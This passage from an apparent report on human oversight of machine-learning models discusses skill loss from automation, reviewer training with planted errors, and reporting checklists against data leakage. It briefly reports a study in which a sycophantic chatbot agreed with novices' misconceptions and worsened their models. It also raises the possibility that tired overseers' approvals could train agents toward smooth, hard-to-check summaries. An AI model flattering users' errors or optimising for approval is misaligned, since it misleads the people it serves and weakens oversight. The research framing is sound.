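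The clearest account of long-term skill loss comes from accounting. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when the company removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Bainbridge's third premise predicts this loss, which occurred over a far longer period than anyone has studied with AI. The finding doesn't show whether the accountants would also have missed an error in the system's output.

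### Which skills oversight needs

Forgetting how to do a task matters for oversight only if people need that skill to notice, diagnose or stop a failure. For example, few reviewers could now fit a regression by hand, but this hardly affects their work.

It helps to separate the steps that someone can check once for everyone from those that need checking at each site. The arithmetic of regression is the same in every hospital, so one good test of a package protects all its users, but the meaning of a diagnosis column varies between hospitals, so somebody has to find it out each time. The table applies this distinction to failures from earlier sections. It is a judgement based on those cases, because nobody seems to have ranked the skills by experiment.

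| Skill | What can stand in for it | Who still needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a model by hand | Tested software and a plot | Hardly anyone |
| Remembering syntax | A search or an AI assistant | Hardly anyone |
| Knowing how the fitting algorithm works | Specialists' tests on data with known answers | A few specialists |
| Tracing which rows reach which step | Programs that detect leaks, in part | Reviewers |
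| Judging whether a score is plausible | Published results for similar patients, in part | Reviewers |
| Knowing when and why staff fill in a field | Nothing general | At least one person on every project |

The third row is a difficult case because most S-Plus users were right not to study its stopping rule, yet the error lasted until a few people who understood the method investigated. A field needs at least a few people with such a skill, but no single employer has much reason to pay to preserve it.

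Automation and skill are least connected in the last row. To learn when a hospital finalises its codes, people work with hospital records or ask someone who does. An analyst who joined the tables by hand may have learned this along the way, or may have copied the column without thinking about when the codes were finalised. Someone who uses an agent can still ask the records clerk, but there is a risk that they never find out they need to ask.

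Debugging, the programming skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, is what a reviewer needs to work out why a pipeline gives a strange result. But the reviewer first has to notice that the result is strange, and knowing the base rate and the scores of earlier models helps more with that than debugging skill does.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent keeps asking for approval, and most requests are harmless, so people stop reading them closely. They then get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting faults, and gradually lose the ability to do either. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write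 smooth summaries, which are even harder to check.

That last step would be new, since an industrial controller doesn't learn what its operator fails to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possible feedback loop but don't show it happening. Their evidence for the loss of ability comes from self-reports, research on older automation and early recordings of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. They also group tiredness with lost skill, although a night's rest may help someone who approves everything by four in the afternoon but won't restore a forgotten skill such as finding a leak.

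Worry about skill loss is common. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, found that the erosion of workers' abilities made up 21.3% of 8,589 scenarios in which agents could cause harm at work. A language model wrote all but 233 of those scenarios, though, so the percentage mostly reflects which harms the model tended to generate.

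Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They write that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is fair, but the second could either support or weaken their argument, because better agents also make fewer mistakes.

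Whether practitioners keep their skills depends largely on whether reviewing counts as practice. Bainbridge thought it could, because operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the plant and thinking about it. A reviewer who checks 50 models a month, 10% of them faulty, has five faulty models to find. If a better agent cuts the share to 1%, there is only one every two months, and the reviewer's skill may well fade.

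That doesn't have to mean that more failures get through. Suppose reviewers check every model and at first catch 60% of the faulty ones. Per 100 models, the formula for undetected failures gives

100 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

With the better agent, even if the reviewers lose all their skill and catch nothing, it gives

100 × 0.01 × (1 − 0) = 1

The organisation is better off with a good agent, even if its reviewers are useless. But if it also builds 500 models instead of 100, five failures get through, which is more than before. It is also worse off if the remaining failures are the most harmful ones. So a loss of skill is most dangerous when agents improve only a little, or when organisations respond to better agents by building far more models.

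### The skills people may gain

Some researchers think people will exchange old skills for new ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes developers and AI as learning from each other while developers move from writing code to directing and checking it. In the Communications article, Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research wants training to focus on critical thinking for work with AI. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University would still require certain skills, including the ability to verify a calculation.

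In a survey and interviews for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers valued learning new technologies faster with AI, while 94 worried about relying on it too much and 88 about gaps in their knowledge. Some felt that using AI to add an unfamiliar technology to a project left them with only a superficial grasp of it.

People who direct agents every day probably get better at specifying a task and dividing it into parts they can check, and both skills are useful for oversight. For example, the request "use only columns that staff complete before discharge" would prevent the leak in the readmission model, but only someone who already knows about the late codes would think to write it. None of the work above measures whether experience in directing agents makes people better at catching failures they did not foresee.

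### The missing measurement

None of these studies tested whether machine-learning practitioners become worse at finding faults in models after relying on AutoML or agents. Kaur and colleagues planted faults for data scientists to find but tested each person only once, so the low detection rate is a baseline and does not show whether their skills changed. Maier and colleagues list whether experienced developers lose skills among the questions that still need long-term research.

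Such a study would be large but not impossible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of faults people find, researchers would need about 385 tests on planted faults before the period of reliance and another 385 after it, if each test counts as an independent trial. With ten faults per person each time, that means around 39 people. The researchers would also need a comparison group that kept building models by hand, to rule out the kinds of alternative explanation that the Polish study could not. Comparing the change in the two groups takes about four times as many people in total, or roughly 150, which is well below the 802 developers at the software company that doubled its output.

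## Whether methods training improves error detection

Methods training strengthens oversight only if it makes people more likely to notice real faults in models that someone else, or an agent, has built. Passing a course is weak evidence that it does. Students answering an exam question about data leakage know what to look for, but a reviewer has to think of leakage unprompted, in a model that may have nothing wrong with it. The Dutch PhD students who seldom checked their assumptions had all taken statistics courses.

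### What trained people believe about p-values

Some people pass or even teach statistics courses without understanding what a p-value means. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested 113 people from six German universities. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, describe the test in detail. Participants read that an experiment comparing two groups of 20 people had produced a p-value of 0.01, then marked six statements about this result as true or false. All six were false. The null hypothesis in the table is the assumption that the treatment makes no difference.

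| False statement | Psychology students who accepted it | Academics not teaching statistics | Statistics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is disproved | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| We know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% |
| The treatment effect is proved | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| We can work out the probability that the effect is real | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| We know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 68% | 67% | 73% |
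| 99% of repeat experiments would give a significant result | 41% | 49% | 37% |

Every student accepted at least one false statement, as did 90% of the academics and 80% of the statistics teachers. Students accepted an average of 2.5 false statements and the teachers 1.9, so years of teaching the subject were associated with only a slightly better score.

Gigerenzer and colleagues' chapter on statistical mistakes misprints the question with 18 degrees of freedom, when two groups of 20 give 38. The error hardly affects the p-value, and all six statements are false either way.

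The 80% figure is less bad than it looks because it counts anyone who got even one of the six statements wrong. Someone who guessed at random on every statement would get at least one wrong 98% of the time. A newer experiment, *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions* (Hefter, 2026), also measured how sure students were of their answers. In that experiment, 98% made at least one mistake, but only 36% had a negative score once their confidence was taken into account. Many of the others who made mistakes were probably guessing.

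Hefter then gave a random half of the 157 students a text of about 400 words that explained the mistakes. Their average score, on a scale from −4 (confidently wrong) to +4 (confidently right), rose from 0.2 to 1.3, while the other students' average stayed at about 0.3 or below. The session took around ten minutes. But the final test used the same six statements and came immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the students would remember the explanation a month later or spot the same mistake in a colleague's report. In an earlier attempt by Falk and Greenbaum, only 13% of students gave the right answer after reading a classic article that warns against these errors.

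*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. It reports misunderstandings in every group, including people with a lot of statistical training. In some of the studies, questions had no correct option or the researchers marked a wrong answer as right.

These studies all tested knowledge, and a teacher who misreads a p-value might still be good at finding data leakage. None of the studies followed people into later work to count the errors they caught.

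### Reviewers who received papers with planted errors

Medical journals have come closer to measuring detection. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five, according to the researchers' abstract for the Peer Review Congress. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others', so the low average was probably not due to reviewers trying less hard because they knew it was a test. Godlee and colleagues were testing whether hiding authors' names or having reviewers sign their reports affected the number of weaknesses found, and neither did.

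The data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested also noticed 25% of the faults in their data. The tasks are too different for the exact match to mean much, but in both cases qualified people missed most of the faults.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package with exercises, or no training. Each reviewer reviewed one paper before the training and was due to review two more afterwards. All three papers described randomised trials, and the researchers had planted nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper.

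| Group | Major errors found two to three months after training | Major errors found about six months after that |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |

Training raised the share of errors found by about ten percentage points at first. Schroter and colleagues report that the benefit was no longer apparent on the last paper. Trained reviewers found more errors in that paper than before, but untrained reviewers improved more, perhaps because the paper was easier or because they had now practised twice. The remaining gap was not significant after adjustment for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7,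 with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90. These figures apparently come from the same last paper. Cochrane has little confidence in the result, and no other trial in its review measured error detection. A small lasting gain is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

Training had a clearer effect on what reviewers recommended. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and on the third, 91% did, compared with 74%. This matters because oversight includes stopping failures as well as noticing them. However, all the papers deserved rejection. Without some sound papers for comparison, the study could not show whether training made reviewers more discerning or only harsher.

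The error counts may understate how many errors reviewers could find, since some probably stopped listing them once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. A course can teach people to check for biased randomisation, but it's harder to teach the context of every study they might review.

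Participants expected more from the training than it delivered. After the workshop, 81% of those who answered thought their reviews would improve, so a journal that judged the course by its feedback forms would have considered it a success.

Training may work better for narrower tasks. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues showed public health professors a short video on how to use a rating scale for grant proposals. The professors then scored proposals more accurately and agreed with one another more. But the video explained what each score meant, and nobody can give a reviewer a list of what is wrong with a new model. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), trained junior researchers with a checklist tool were better than journals' usual process at finding inadequate reporting. They had both the training and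 the tool, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

Longer training might help more. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though people who choose such training may already be more careful. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (2014) suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers once they start reviewing. This is speculation, but if true, it would be a reason to put error-finding exercises in degree courses.

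### A readmission model with a planted leak

In an exercise for model reviewers, a trainer could take a sound readmission model with an AUC of 0.66 and add one column, "follow-up call", which records whether a nurse reached the patient by phone a week after discharge. Patients already back in hospital don't answer their home phone, so "not reached" partly reveals the outcome, and the AUC rises to 0.79. Trainees would get the code, the data, the feature list and a summary that recommends release, and would have an hour to decide whether to approve the model and explain why.

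The numbers are invented, and the table is a judgement about what people would notice, not a result.

| What the trainee can do | What the trainee probably notices | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool | The code works and the score has gone up | Approve |
| Apply a standard methods course | No patient is in both the training and test sets, and calibration is good | Approve |
| Compare the score with earlier models | 0.79 is surprisingly high for readmission | Ask for an explanation |
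| Test the features one at a time | The score falls to 0.66 without the call column | Ask what the column means |
| Find out when staff fill in each field | The column is still empty on the day of discharge | Reject, and name the cause |

The trainee in the second row ran the right checks, but those checks find other faults. The trainee in the fourth row has located the fault but could still approve the model, because there is an innocent explanation. People who are hard to reach may live alone or be too ill to answer, and only the date of the call rules that out. Trainees who don't know the hospital can still reach the right conclusion by asking, so the trainer should make a nurse or records clerk available and note who contacts them.

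People's habits will also affect what they find. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts check an AI assistant's analyses. The way the analysts worked reflected their backgrounds in programming, analysis and particular tools. A programmer might read the code for the call column line by line and find nothing wrong with it.

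Some trainees should get the sound version, or trainees will learn that rejecting is always correct. The next exercise should contain a different kind of fault, since a trainee who has just seen a late column will look for another. The trainer also needs to test how hard the fault is to find, because a fault that everyone or no one finds can't distinguish between trainees. *Two4Two* (2021) gives an example of a useful level of difficulty. It planted two biases in an image classifier, and of 30 participants, 43% noticed one and 47% noticed the other.

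### Designs for people who work with agents

The four main proposals for keeping people able to check automated work are to have them practise finding planted faults, build a model by hand before using the tool, work without the tool at regular intervals, and delegate more only after they have shown they can check the results. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, combines most of these in a four-year curriculum for engineers who will supervise AI agents. First-year students solve problems mostly unaided, with AI as a tutor. In the second year, they use AI for limited tasks and look for planted defects in its work. They supervise an agent through longer tasks in the third year and direct teams of agents in the fourth. Alenezi writes that students who have never caught a confident agent in a mistake have learned to defer to it rather than verify its work.

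The curriculum is a design based on earlier research, and Alenezi acknowledges that it has not itself been empirically validated. The evidence is stronger for some of its parts than for others.

In the largest trial of planted faults, reported in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who were using an AI assistant in a first programming course in Auckland. Whenever the assistant wrote correct code, the software tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. Among students whose first code had a planted bug and who responded by editing it, 92% got it working without asking the assistant again, typically by changing about four characters. But the teachers had warned the students to expect mistakes, and a failed test showed them that something was wrong, so the study measured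 how well they fixed bugs more than whether they noticed them. It had no comparison group and no later test without warnings, so we don't know whether the practice made anyone better at finding faults.

The case for having trainees first build a model by hand rests on indirect evidence, such as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers. Doing so will probably teach trainees to notice silent failures only if someone points those failures out.

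Regular unaided practice may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those cases still fell, although AI may not have been the cause. Nobody has tested how much unaided practice a model reviewer would need.

Staged permission requires a reliable measure of skill, which takes more faults than a short course is likely to include. Suppose a hospital lets staff approve an agent's models once they find at least 60% of the faults planted in a test. If the test has ten faults, someone who finds half of such faults on average has a 38% chance of passing, and someone who finds 70% on average has a 15% chance of failing. With 40 faults, those risks fall to 13% and 6%. If each faulty model contains one fault and takes an hour to check, testing each person on 40 faults takes a working week, plus the time spent checking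 sound models.

Another approach is to teach people where a particular AI model tends to go wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why earlier attempts to do this with language models failed. It proposes judging the teaching by whether users can predict the model's errors, rather than by the combined accuracy of user and model. This is sensible, since combined accuracy can rise simply because the model is good. However, a list of one model's weaknesses may go out of date with the next release.

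### Who would be trained and who would pay

Schroter and colleagues judged the gain from their course too small to recommend it. Extending the course would cost little, since the package that people used at home worked as well as a full day with instructors. But only 609 of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. Voluntary training may therefore miss many of the people who need it most.

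An employer could make the training compulsory, but it would be paying for skills that staff can take to their next job. Universities could spread the cost over many employers, but a degree course can't cover details specific to one workplace, such as when a hospital's nurses make their calls. It would make sense for universities to teach students to ask about such details, and for each employer to teach staff about its own data.

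Writing the exercises also costs money. Pădurean and colleagues produced theirs automatically by having a language model write up to five faulty versions of a program and keeping the first that ran but failed the tests. This doesn't work for a leak, because a leak passes every test and improves the score. Trainers could borrow a method from *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning research. It plants a realistic flaw in an experiment from a published paper. Human reviewers then compare the two designs without knowing which is the original, and judge whether the flaw is real and important. Each item takes expert time, but many employers could share the finished exercises.

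The entry effect makes it hard to train everyone who builds models. If a tool lets 100 hospital staff build models and five people review them, a day of training for each builder takes 100 working days. Training each reviewer for ten days would take 50. That is a better use of training time as long as the reviewers check every model.

A small increase in output can also cancel the benefit of training. Suppose reviewers check 100 models a year, ten of which have one serious fault each. If they catch 24% of the faults, like the untrained BMJ reviewers, 7.6 get through. If training raises this to 34%, 6.6 get through. But if staff then build 110 models and the reviewers still have time for only 100, 7.6 get through again. The BMJ reviewers also had plenty of time by the standards of a busy software team, spending nearly two hours on each paper with or without training, according to *Impact of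 interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016).

AI tutors could make training much cheaper, but they may agree with a learner's mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 machine-learning novices to improve two models, each with four planted errors such as unscaled features or badly unbalanced data. Each participant worked on one model with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that went along with them. With the agreeable chatbot, participants kept more of their false beliefs, followed more unhelpful advice and ended up with worse models. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

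## Whether reporting checklists prevent or expose errors

A reporting checklist lists what authors must disclose about how they made a study or model, such as how they divided the data. Without one, even trained reviewers have to think of the right questions themselves. The best-known example, CONSORT, dates from 1996 and covers randomised trials in medicine. Researchers have since written several checklists for machine learning.

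### How a checklist could reduce undetected failures

A checklist can remind authors of something they know but have forgotten. An analyst who understands the problem of repeat patients but overlooked it this time may read an item about duplicates and split the data again. In the formula for undetected failures, this lowers p, the share of faulty models. The reminder works only if the author understands the item.

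A checklist can also make authors disclose facts for others to judge. An analyst who has never heard of data leakage can still ask a nurse when follow-up calls take place and write "a week after discharge". A reader then has to realise that the calls happen too late to be used in a prediction made on the day of discharge. Disclosure can raise d, the detection rate, but only if readers have the skill the author lacks. It also gives skilled readers more evidence to check. Luo and colleagues' automated reviewer found far more faults once it had the logs and code.

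Finally, a journal or hospital can refuse to publish or release anything without a completed form. This can raise r, the share of models that someone reviews. If a clerk checks only that every box is filled in, any answer will pass. Rejecting poor answers requires someone who can tell them from good ones and has the authority to reject them.

### Checklists for machine learning

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets as a remedy for the leakage they had found in 17 fields. The sheets require authors to argue that the training and test data never mix, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population that the scientific claim is about. Some authors would discover a leak while trying to write the argument. Reviewers, who rarely have time to rerun code, would have a specific statement to question. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the sheets would have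 exposed the leaks in all four civil war papers. However, they already knew where those leaks were, so their conclusion doesn't show what the original authors would have written on the sheets.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for a whole study, not just leakage. It has 32 items in eight modules, from the study's goals to the limits of its results. Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine drew on three earlier checklists, discussed a draft online, removed items that would apply to few studies, and flagged unclear wording. They also wrote guidance for each item.

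Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated a 2015 reporting checklist for models that predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes. They began with 65 possible items and held two rounds of online voting, with 170 people completing the first and 200 the second. They dropped, merged or reworded items that had less than 70% support in the first round. Then 28 people met to discuss 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute. The final checklist has 27 items, or 52 if the parts of each item are counted separately.

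Experts agree that these checklist items are important, but their agreement does not show that answering them prevents errors. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality and does not tell authors how to build a model, so an author who accurately reports a method with data leakage has still complied with it.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has its own checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists the 15 questions from 2024, none of which mentions leakage.

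| Checklist | Intended for | Length | Item closest to the late diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model info sheets | Science that uses a model's score as evidence | Three main arguments | Argue that every feature is legitimate |
| REFORMS | Science that uses a model's score as evidence | 32 items | Justify that each feature is legitimate and does not cause leakage |
| TRIPOD+AI | Clinical prediction models | 52 items and subitems | Define all predictors, including how and when they were measured |
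| NeurIPS 2024 | Machine-learning research | 15 questions | Give the training and test details needed to understand the results |

### One item, two answers

Suppose the hospital's analyst has to complete the REFORMS item on features for a readmission model. The model includes the late diagnosis codes and the "follow-up call" column from the training exercise. The analyst could write:

"All features come from hospital records and are clinically relevant. We found no leakage."

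The analyst may believe every word, but a reader learns nothing that would help to check it. A more informative answer would state that the model makes its prediction on the day of discharge, and then give a time for each column:

| Column | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Admissions clerk | At admission |
| Earlier admissions | Records system | At admission |
| Final diagnosis codes | Coding staff | After discharge |
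| Follow-up call | Nurse | One week after discharge |

Anyone can see that the last two rows are a problem, even without knowing statistics. The analyst would probably notice the problem first, because filling in the table means asking staff when they do these things.

A separate row for each column isn't always practical, since a model can have hundreds of features. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore let authors justify a whole group of features with one argument, but that argument may not hold for every column in the group. "Diagnoses from the patient's record" describes both the diagnosis at admission and the codes that staff finalise after discharge. An author could also satisfy the TRIPOD+AI wording by honestly writing that doctors made the diagnosis during the stay, without mentioning that staff finalised the code later.

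### What happened when journals required checklists

The strongest test of a checklist comes from animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015. ARRIVE is a checklist for reporting animal experiments. For a random half of the manuscripts, the journal told authors to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 points without knowing which group each paper came from.

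No paper in either group met every point that applied to it. The median paper met 37% of them without the request and 40% with it. Reporting clearly improved on only one of the 38 points. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. Laboratories know these details, so authors can add them in a sentence. Blinding, where the person measuring the results doesn't know which animals had the treatment, matters more for avoiding bias. About 19% of papers in each group reported it. The request also raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

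PLOS ONE staff never compared the completed forms with the manuscripts, and they let a paper proceed if its authors ignored two requests for the form. The trial therefore tested the effect of requesting a form without checking it against the paper. Some items were also hard to apply. When assessors judged whether a paper stated its unit of analysis (for example, a single animal or a whole cage), they agreed no more often than expected by chance. If trained assessors can't agree on what satisfies an item, authors will probably struggle to apply it too.

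The Nature journals had better results with a shorter checklist. Since May 2013, authors have had to complete it while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares 443 of their papers from before and after the change with 436 papers on similar topics in other journals. For animal experiments, assessors looked for statements about randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. In the Nature journals, 0 of 203 papers covered all four before the change and 31 of 189 (16%) did afterwards. In the other journals, 1 of 164 did before and 1 of 189 after.

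A paper could satisfy the blinding item by stating that nobody was blinded, so better reporting did not have to mean better experiments.

| Animal experiments in Nature journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authors reported blinding | 8 of 198 | 42 of 184 |
| Authors said they had not used blinding | 3 of 198 | 73 of 184 |
| Authors reported calculating the sample size in advance | 4 of 196 | 27 of 182 |
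| Authors said they had not calculated it | 3 of 196 | 90 of 182 |

Most of the improvement came from authors who admitted that they had not taken the precaution. Readers then know to trust the result less, but the experiment is as weak as before. Even the rise in reported blinding may be mostly a change in reporting, since authors filled in the form after doing most of their experiments, though some may have known about the checklist beforehand and planned for it.

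The share of papers that reported checking the assumptions of their statistical tests also rose from 9% to 27%, while in the other journals it rose from 9% to 12%. A share of 27% is still low, but it is far higher than in the clinical psychology papers that Ernst and Albers reviewed. Reporting a check does not show that it was done correctly, and neither the Nature study nor the PLOS ONE trial counted wrong results.

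The results may have differed between the journals because the Nature checklist was shorter and authors completed it at revision, when they had already invested in publishing there. The PLOS ONE study was also a randomised trial, whereas the Nature result could reflect something else that changed at those journals in 2013.

Evidence on CONSORT is more extensive but less direct. *Simple decision-tree tool to facilitate author identification of reporting guidelines during submission* cites a review of 50 studies, covering more than 16,000 trials, that linked journals' endorsement of CONSORT to more complete reporting on 22 of 25 items. Journals that endorse a checklist may also be stricter in other ways, which could explain some of the link. Endorsement can also involve little enforcement. In another review, 106 of 168 leading medical journals mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors,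 but only 38% of those 106 required a completed form.

### Do machine-learning authors follow the checklists?

The most encouraging figures for machine learning concern shared code and data. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the materials needed to reproduce their results. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended sharing these materials, the proportion rose to more than 75%. There was no comparison group, and sharing may have been growing anyway. Sharing code is still valuable, because Kapoor and Narayanan could find the leaks in the civil war studies only by examining code.

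Publishing TRIPOD+AI has had less visible effect so far. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) compares 214 abstracts from before the checklist with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number who had the outcome rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. No abstract in either period met all four criteria it examined. But 18 months is a short time, and many of the researchers who wrote the later abstracts may never have seen the checklist.

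Reviews of full papers also find large gaps. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2026) found that reporting was on average 54% complete across 13 studies. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) found averages of 28% for machine-learning studies and 38% for studies that used conventional statistics. That comparison is unfair to the machine-learning studies because the reviewers scored the conventional ones against the older TRIPOD checklist. Many of the machine-learning papers also probably predate TRIPOD+AI, so their low scores can't show that the newer checklist failed.

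A reader would need some of the missing details to find a leak. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a review of 75 studies, found that authors did not consistently describe when predictors were measured or how missing data were handled. Without those details, a reader could not tell whether a model had the same problem as the readmission model.

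### When authors don't understand the question

The main objection to checklists is that people who don't understand an item will tick it anyway. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (2025) found that only one of 140 studies had published a completed TRIPOD checklist. That study met 52% of the requirements, slightly below the median of 57% for all the studies.

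*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared the submitted checklists with the papers for 12 randomised trials. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, and none of their authors had used it. The other six had the right version, but only one of those checklists matched its paper on all six items examined. In another trial, the authors claimed to have explained how they hid the next treatment from the people enrolling patients, but they wrote only that someone had picked a card blindly. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstand the items, and that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. Twelve trials are too few to estimate reliably how often checklists and papers disagree.

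A checklist could be worse than none if a completed form falsely reassures reviewers and they examine the paper less closely. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this risk, and accept that subtle leaks may get through in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. They reply that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than no statement at all. Blanco and colleagues, for example, could find the mismatches only because three journals published the authors' forms. But those mismatches had already got through peer review, so recording a statement doesn't mean that anyone will check it.

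Checking a claim about leakage is also harder than comparing a form with a paper. On their project's website, Kapoor and Narayanan note that readers cannot verify an info sheet unless they can reproduce the analysis. Reproducing it is often impossible. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it. They also describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers with the authors' help and succeeded with seven.

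A hospital can check answers more easily because it has its own data and staff. Suppose it checks each answer on a form with a probability of one in five. If an analyst has given three false answers, the hospital has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of checking at least one of them. The person checking still has to recognise that the answer is false, but they can check some answers, such as when nurses make their calls, just by asking a nurse.

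### Language models and the form

A language model can now write a fluent answer to every item on a checklist, so a completed checklist is weaker evidence than it used to be that the author thought about the questions. Language models could also help check the answers. Goldberg and colleagues tested this at NeurIPS 2024 with an assistant based on GPT-4. Authors could submit a paper and its checklist before the deadline and get comments on each answer. The conference's reviewers never saw these comments.

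The assistant received 234 submissions. Only 63 authors answered a survey afterwards, and about 70% of them found it useful. Inaccuracy came up in 20 of the 52 responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14. The assistant recommended improvements to between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission, so its warnings were little help in telling careful papers from careless ones.

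Authors mostly used the comments to improve their checklist answers. Fourteen said they would add detail to these answers, six said they would add detail about experiments, data or computing, and two said they would correct a wrong answer. When authors resubmitted a paper with a rewritten justification, the new version was more than twice as long in over half of cases. Some of the extra text may help readers, but it is not evidence that the research improved. Goldberg and colleagues also found that made-up justifications could mislead the assistant.

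In another test, language models had the opposite problem and raised too few objections. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, asked 16 models to check 150 published trials against 37 CONSORT items. Experts had judged about 15% of the items to be missing or inadequate. The best F1 score for finding these was 0.385, where 1 is perfect, although leading models scored almost 0.9 on properly reported items. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 81% of all items correctly, but answering "compliant" every time would have been correct for about 70%.

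The models often marked missing information as "not applicable". If a paper did not mention any changes to the trial's methods, for example, a model would decide that the item about changes did not apply, even though the authors should have addressed it. The models also confused generating a random sequence with concealing it. Human authors had struggled with the same two items in the trials that Blanco and colleagues examined. These models are all out of date now, so current ones may do much better.

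*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) reports a better result with abstracts, which contain much less text to search. The best combination of model and prompt was right 85% of the time. Like the 81%, that figure alone doesn't show how many omissions the model found.

None of these experiments had an AI agent complete a checklist for a model it had built. An agent would have some advantages over a forgetful analyst, since it can check every column and look up each step in its own log. But the hospital's files may not record when nurses make their calls, and an agent could assume from the column's name that the information is available at discharge. The hospital could require the name of a staff member who has confirmed when the information in each group of columns becomes available, so that at least one person has to ask.

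## Automated checks and tests of human understanding

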